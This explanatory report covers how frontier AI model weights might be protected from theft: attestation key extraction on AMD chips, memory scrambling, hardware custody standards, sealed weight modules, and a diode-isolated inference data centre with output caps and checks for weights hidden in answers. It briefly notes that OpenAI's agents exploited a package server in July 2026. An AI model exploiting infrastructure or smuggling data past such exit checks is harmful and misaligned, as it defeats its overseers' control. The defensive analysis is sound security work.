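*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs only software, so guarding the building doesn't stop it. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation to have the company's current TEE. From there, they extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with this secret could make a machine with outdated, vulnerable software appear fully updated. The researchers demonstrated this only on Milan, so a company can protect itself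 by refusing attestations from that generation.

Attestation also depends on digital signatures, which AMD's processors make with a public-key method called ECDSA. If the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 affect ECDSA, an attacker might be able to forge attestations without touching a server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed such breakthroughs among the risks.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

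CloakLM, presented by Jain and colleagues in June 2026, is a software defence for weights that sit unencrypted in an AI chip's memory. It protects against someone who copies the raw memory from outside, for example through another machine on the same network or a device on the link between the chip and the main processor. Software normally loads a model's layers in order, each in a continuous stretch of memory, so a thief can easily reassemble the model from a raw copy.

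CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte pieces. It can shuffle the pieces again while the model runs. It also fills the link to the main processor with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over it.

The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, the same method could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. Loading the largest model took about 35 seconds longer, but replies were no slower.

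The eight-minute delay wouldn't matter to a thief with lasting access, so protection depends mainly on the scrambling. Sixty-four megabytes make 32 pieces, which can go in more than 10³⁵ orders, and the attack in the test tried orders until the model worked. A cleverer attacker might recognise which pieces belong together from patterns in the numbers and so need far fewer attempts. Jain and colleagues tested only existing attacks and describe their aim as raising the thief's costs.

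CloakLM also assumes the host is trustworthy. An intruder who controls the host can look up where each piece went. CloakLM therefore cannot replace a TEE, though it could make stolen memory less useful if someone got past one.

### Weights on a customer's hardware

Some customers, such as governments, want to run a model on their own machines, in a building the AI company doesn't control. The Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, lets the model's owner set conditions that a machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights.

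Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a process for releasing the key that is similar to the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. A program on the customer's machine requests a single-use number from a key server. The machine returns an attestation that includes this number, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The key server checks the signatures and the software, and checks that the owner has not withdrawn its approval. It sends the key only if every check passes.

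OPAQUE reported running this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public version is much weaker evidence because its demonstration runs as one ordinary program with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. All 91 of its tests check the software's logic, and none verifies a real AI chip's signatures. A company would have to test the system on the hardware it planned to use.

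The key server can't distinguish a genuine attestation from one signed with a stolen key. Help Net Security notes that OPAQUE acknowledges the published physical attacks. TEE.fail works best when the attacker has time and privacy, and a customer with the machine in its own building has as much of both as it likes. The owner can later refuse to release the key again, but a customer who has broken the protection once already has the weights.

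For now, this kind of standard suits models whose theft the owner could survive, and customers who have something to lose if they are caught. A company shouldn't rely on it to keep a covered model from a foreign government that owns the building.

### A module that does nothing else

In 2024, RAND suggested running a model inside a sealed device. Gekker and colleagues call this device a secure weight module and propose a way to develop it. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and research helped rank the agenda's priorities. The module came eighth in importance, and wider use of TEEs came fourth.

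A TEE relies on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would keep the weights in a separate memory that the owner could write to only once, with fixed connections to the circuits that do the calculations. A second, independent part of the chip would watch for invalid operations. Because the module would have no instruction for copying the weights out, an attacker attempting a composition attack would have far fewer operations to use. The design might also be simple enough for engineers to prove some of its security properties mathematically.

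Banks and other companies already use sealed devices to protect encryption keys, but the chips inside are fairly simple. A secure weight module needs the power of a full AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. Gekker and colleagues want it to run less than 10 per cent slower than an unprotected chip. Its owner would also need a way to update it without creating an opening for an attacker.

Even a perfect module can't prevent distillation, because it has to produce replies. Gekker and colleagues suggest withholding the model's reasoning and its detailed probabilities, adding a little noise to the output, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. They consider the problem unsolved for many uses.

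Specialist firms estimate that tamper resistance against the strongest states will take between 18 months and four years to develop. Counting from July 2026, development would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030. The complete module is probably several years from production. The SL5 Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, so the first data centres built to its standard will probably have to use ordinary commercial AI chips and rely on the building to keep attackers away from them.

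## A data centre built around one-way links

Today's AI chips can't protect the weights from someone who can tamper with the machines, so the building and its connections have to. Most guidance adds controls to an ordinary data centre. For example, Guo and Tomlinson start from the design of existing supercomputers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead proposes a new kind of facility that only runs trained models. RAND aims it at SL5, the level it had judged unachievable two years earlier.

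RAND divides this secure inference data centre into realms, or separate security domains. Data enters and leaves through data diodes, devices that physically let it travel in only one direction. Engineers prove mathematically that the protocols between realms follow their rules.

### How a data diode works

A typical data diode sends data as flashes of light along an optical fibre. The sending device has a light source but no sensor, and the receiving device has a sensor but no light source. An intruder who controls both devices still can't send anything back along the fibre, because no password or software flaw can make the sensor emit light.

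A firewall rule meant to allow traffic in only one direction usually leaves a return path, because most programs on a network use a protocol in which the receiver confirms what has arrived. The firewall has to let those confirmations back through. Software identifies them, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software, or steals an administrator's password, can widen the return path. OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* similarly contrasts rules that depend on careful configuration with boundaries that physics enforces. OPSWAT sells diodes, but the argument is sound, and it expects diodes to complement firewalls rather than replace them.

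The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. Diode systems usually deal with this by putting a computer at each end. The sending computer confirms receipt to the program that sent the data, then transmits the data with extra information for repairing errors. If too much data is lost to repair, somebody has to notice and send it again.

A diode also controls the direction of data but not its content. An inbound diode at the Natanz plant would have let Stuxnet through. The same kind of diode would have hindered OpenAI's agents much more in July 2026, because the package server they exploited had to send requests to the internet. Staff outside would instead have had to choose the packages and push them in.

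### Why a question and an answer need two paths

A single diode can carry questions in or answers out, so a centre that does both needs two. Data can then travel in a loop, so the centre isn't strictly air-gapped. But because each diode carries data in only one direction, even an intruder who fully controls the inside can't send the weights out through the inbound diode, and nobody can break in through the outbound one.

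The weights can still leave through the outbound diode. Suppose an attacker gets hostile code inside, perhaps in a tampered chip or through a question that exploits a flaw in the software that reads it. The attacker can then send the code instructions as ordinary questions and receive pieces of the weights in the answers. The diode also doesn't limit how much data leaves. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte model compressed 14-fold would take under 20 minutes to send.

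The exit therefore needs other defences. It should accept only plain text in a fixed format, send it at fixed times, cap the total amount sent, and check for data hidden in the wording. A centre with few users can set a very low cap. If 1,000 officials each receive 30 kilobytes a day, the total is 30 megabytes a day, and stealing the compressed model would take about 13 years even if every byte were stolen data. If the check on wording left only 0.5 per cent of the output usable for hidden data, the theft would take about 2,600 years.

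Armies and intelligence agencies have a similar problem when they connect networks with different levels of secrecy. A diode is enough to bring files into the more secret network without letting secrets out. To move files out, they use a guard, a cross-domain device that inspects the content and blocks anything that breaks its rules. *Unpacking Cross-Domain Technology*, by Owl Cyber Defense, which makes such devices, describes filtering and validating data in both directions. Many of these devices are suitable only for physically isolated rooms, which would not be a problem for an AI data centre. But a guard that checks for secret markings or forbidden file types wouldn't detect weights hidden in the choice of ordinary words, so the data centre would need a new kind of check on outgoing data.

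These measures don't stop signals that bypass the cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes the same problem for network taps that inspectors might use to enforce an AI treaty, since the taps work only if they intercept nearly all communication. Diodes have the same weakness, so the building still needs shielding and control over its power supply.

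### Designing the centre like a factory

In March, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) presented what appears to be the same design. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a safety engineering method that starts from the losses an organisation can't accept and works back to the constraints that would prevent them. They listed the steps needed to run a data centre, aggressively removed unnecessary steps and features, then defined how each remaining part must behave.

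They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose facility has "limited upside" and suggested thinking of the data centre as a factory. A factory can refuse any delivery it doesn't need for its product, whereas an ordinary data centre has to accept almost any program its customers want to run.

The second column of the table gives their five decisions. The benefits and costs are inferred.

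| Topic | Decision | Likely benefit | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delay-tolerant and intermittent | Time to check every answer before releasing it | Slow conversations, and little use for agents that need outside tools |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No update server or remote login to attack | Known flaws stay until someone replaces the software by hand |
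| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Fewer features that could contain flaws | Higher price, because few customers share the development cost |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Fewer chances to bring in a drive or a tampered part | Repairs wait for inspected spare parts |
| People | As few as possible on site | Fewer insiders | Broken chips may stay switched off until a scheduled visit |

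"No networking" presumably means fixed links between particular machines, instead of a general network on which any machine can try to contact any other. The chips must still exchange data, because a large model runs on many chips at once.

These decisions also support one another. Fixed software reduces the need for technicians, and accepting delays means nobody has to rush in to repair a fault. An ordinary company would find it hard to adopt only one of them. If it promised customers an answer within seconds, for instance, it would need staff and spare parts close at hand.

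### One question from arrival to answer

Suppose an emergency planner asks which hospitals to evacuate first in a flood. The names of the realms and the order of the steps below are inferred from RAND's principles, Comer and Young's decisions and how diodes usually work.

1. The planner sends the question to a machine in an intake realm, outside the protected area. This machine checks the planner's identity, converts the question to plain text and gives it a number.
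2. The question passes through the inbound diode. The intake machine gets no confirmation.
3. In the inference realm, a small program rejects anything that doesn't match the permitted format. Accepted questions wait for the next batch. The servers then run the model, using weights that staff installed on an earlier visit.
4. The answer goes to an exit realm, which checks it for hidden data, counts it against the cap and pads it to a standard length. The exit realm holds the answer until the next scheduled release.
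5. The answer passes through the outbound diode to a delivery machine, which uses the number to match it to the planner. If nothing arrives, the planner has to ask again.

If the centre released answers every 15 minutes, the planner could ask ten questions, each depending on the previous answer, in two and a half hours. An AI agent that had to consult outside tools 200 times would need more than two days. The delay depends mainly on how long the checks take, so faster checks would make the centre useful for more kinds of work.

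### What formal verification proves

Engineers normally test a program by trying many inputs, which can miss the one that an attacker finds. In formal verification, they write down exactly what the program must do and prove that it does so for every possible input. Another program checks each step of the proof.

The cap at the exit is a good example because the proof is short. Suppose the exit may send *R* bytes per second on average, with bursts of up to *B* bytes. It keeps an allowance, *a*, which starts at *B*. Every second it adds *R* to the allowance, up to a maximum of *B*. It releases an answer of *L* bytes only if *L* is no larger than *a*, and then subtracts *L* from *a*. If *S* is the total sent after *t* seconds, the following is always true:

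S + a ≤ B + R × t

At the start, *S* is 0 and *a* is *B*, so the two sides are equal. Each second adds *R* to the right side and at most *R* to the left. Sending an answer adds *L* to *S* and subtracts *L* from *a*, so the left side doesn't change. Since *a* never falls below zero, *S* cannot exceed *B* + *R* × *t*. For the 1,000 officials, *R* would be about 350 bytes per second.

The proof isn't specific to any particular attack, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of. *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* presents this as the method's main advantage for defending against AI systems that may be cleverer than their designers. It adds that the protection depends on writing the right specification.

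The specification leaves out a lot. It limits the number of bytes but allows all of them to be stolen weights. It depends on the clock being right, so an attacker who made the clock run 1,000 times too fast would get 1,000 times the allowance. It doesn't cover a second cable that someone forgot to remove. It describes an ideal program, whereas the real one stores its numbers in limited space and runs on a chip that may have faults. Engineers can extend the proof to cover some of these gaps, but each extension takes more work and relies on new assumptions.

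Even careful work can leave a gap between a proof and a running system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The system exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and its developers don't promise that all three match. To check, people have to read the formal statements by hand.

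FlashProve could eventually be useful at the exit of a data centre like RAND's. Its verifier needs a 6.5-megabyte file instead of the weights, so in principle a machine could check where an answer came from without holding another copy of the model. But for a model with 400 billion weights, producing the proofs had an overhead of about 72 times per chip.

Tests can also find flaws after formal verification. Will Wilson, head of the software-testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on it and then found more flaws with its own tests, according to Inc. Russia.

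### Can anyone build it now?

RAND says that companies can build such centres today with proven technologies. This is fair for much of the equipment, since manufacturers already sell diodes and governments have long built shielded, guarded rooms.

Formal verification has also worked in practice, though mostly on small systems. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists landmarks such as seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a program that translates source code for the processor. Expert teams spent years building them, and engineers traditionally had to redo much of a proof whenever the requirements changed. Software that doesn't change avoids most of that repetition. In a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a formally verified system kept an autonomous aircraft secure against testers who had physical access to it.

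AI now makes proofs much faster to write. ETV Bharat (2026, in Punjabi) reports that Google DeepMind verified the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote over six million lines of proof, and human experts reviewed every specification. The work took four weeks instead of the years an expert team would usually need. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. A protocol that passes short text messages between realms is probably simpler than Signal's, so verifying it looks achievable.

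RAND is more cautious in its other work about applying the method to AI infrastructure. In 2026, it surveyed 23 experts on the subject. The study, as summarised in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), asks whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure" this infrastructure and describes them as "potentially" able to show that systems behave as specified. RAND's security centre also funds Galois' *High Voltage*, a project to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, which encrypts network connections. Galois expects AI to cut the work from person-years to person-days, but says it still has to prove that the approach works at scale.

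Verifying the software that runs the model is a larger job. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by the British research agency ARIA to build such software with machine-checked proofs. Running a model is well suited to such proofs because the correct result has a precise mathematical definition. But the project was still at an early stage in November 2026. Gekker and colleagues also list verified limits on outgoing data among the projects that still need to be done.

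Some of the checks at the exit also need development. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. That is cheap compared with a data centre, but it only covers a prototype. Tamper-resistant AI chips may take years to develop.

A company could therefore start building now and fairly soon have a strong boundary that uses diodes, a low cap and a few small verified programs. It is much less certain that the whole centre would stop the strongest states. RAND recommends beginning with detailed design and prototypes, so "today" seems to mean that a project could start without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

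### Frontier models on classified networks

Governments already run some of the most capable models without an internet connection. In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. Fortune (2024) reported that a Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to operate fully separated from the internet. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the cloud.

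In May 2026, the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its classified networks. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the agreements cover networks for secret data (Impact Level 6) and for the most highly classified systems (Impact Level 7).

These deployments show that a frontier model can do useful work on an isolated network. They are weaker evidence that such a network can protect the weights, because their main purpose is to protect the government's data. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argues for air-gapped AI almost entirely as a way to protect data. It warns that a cloud provider can see its customers' questions, and cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. An isolated network also keeps remote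 thieves away from the weights, but none of the public accounts describe a cap on output or a check for hidden data.

The military also wants more flexibility than RAND's design offers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that after a contract dispute, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies by September. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, wanted several models because the leading one may change every month. In a centre with fixed software and restricted deliveries, each change of model would require a controlled visit and perhaps new proofs.

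OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has similar requirements. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* says that OpenAI runs and updates its own safety filters and that its security-cleared engineers support the work. Both need regular access, which RAND's design tries to avoid.

Restrictions like these slow users down. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified platform, which doesn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. A data centre that delays answers would be even more restrictive.

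RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a slightly odd fit, because a planner dealing with a flood may not be able to wait for the next batch. The design seems better suited to preparing for disasters or analysing intelligence reports overnight.

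The centre is designed to run trained models, and its fixed software and limited connections would presumably rule out training. This could become a problem for the Pentagon, which plans to let AI companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The resulting weights would contain military secrets, so the government would have its own strong reason to protect them. It could run such a model in a centre like RAND's, but would need another, similarly secure facility to train it.

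Commercial models have the same problem. The company that trained a model has the weights before a copy enters the centre, and it normally keeps its own copy. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, so a foreign intelligence service would do better to steal the weights from them than to try to get past the centre's diodes.
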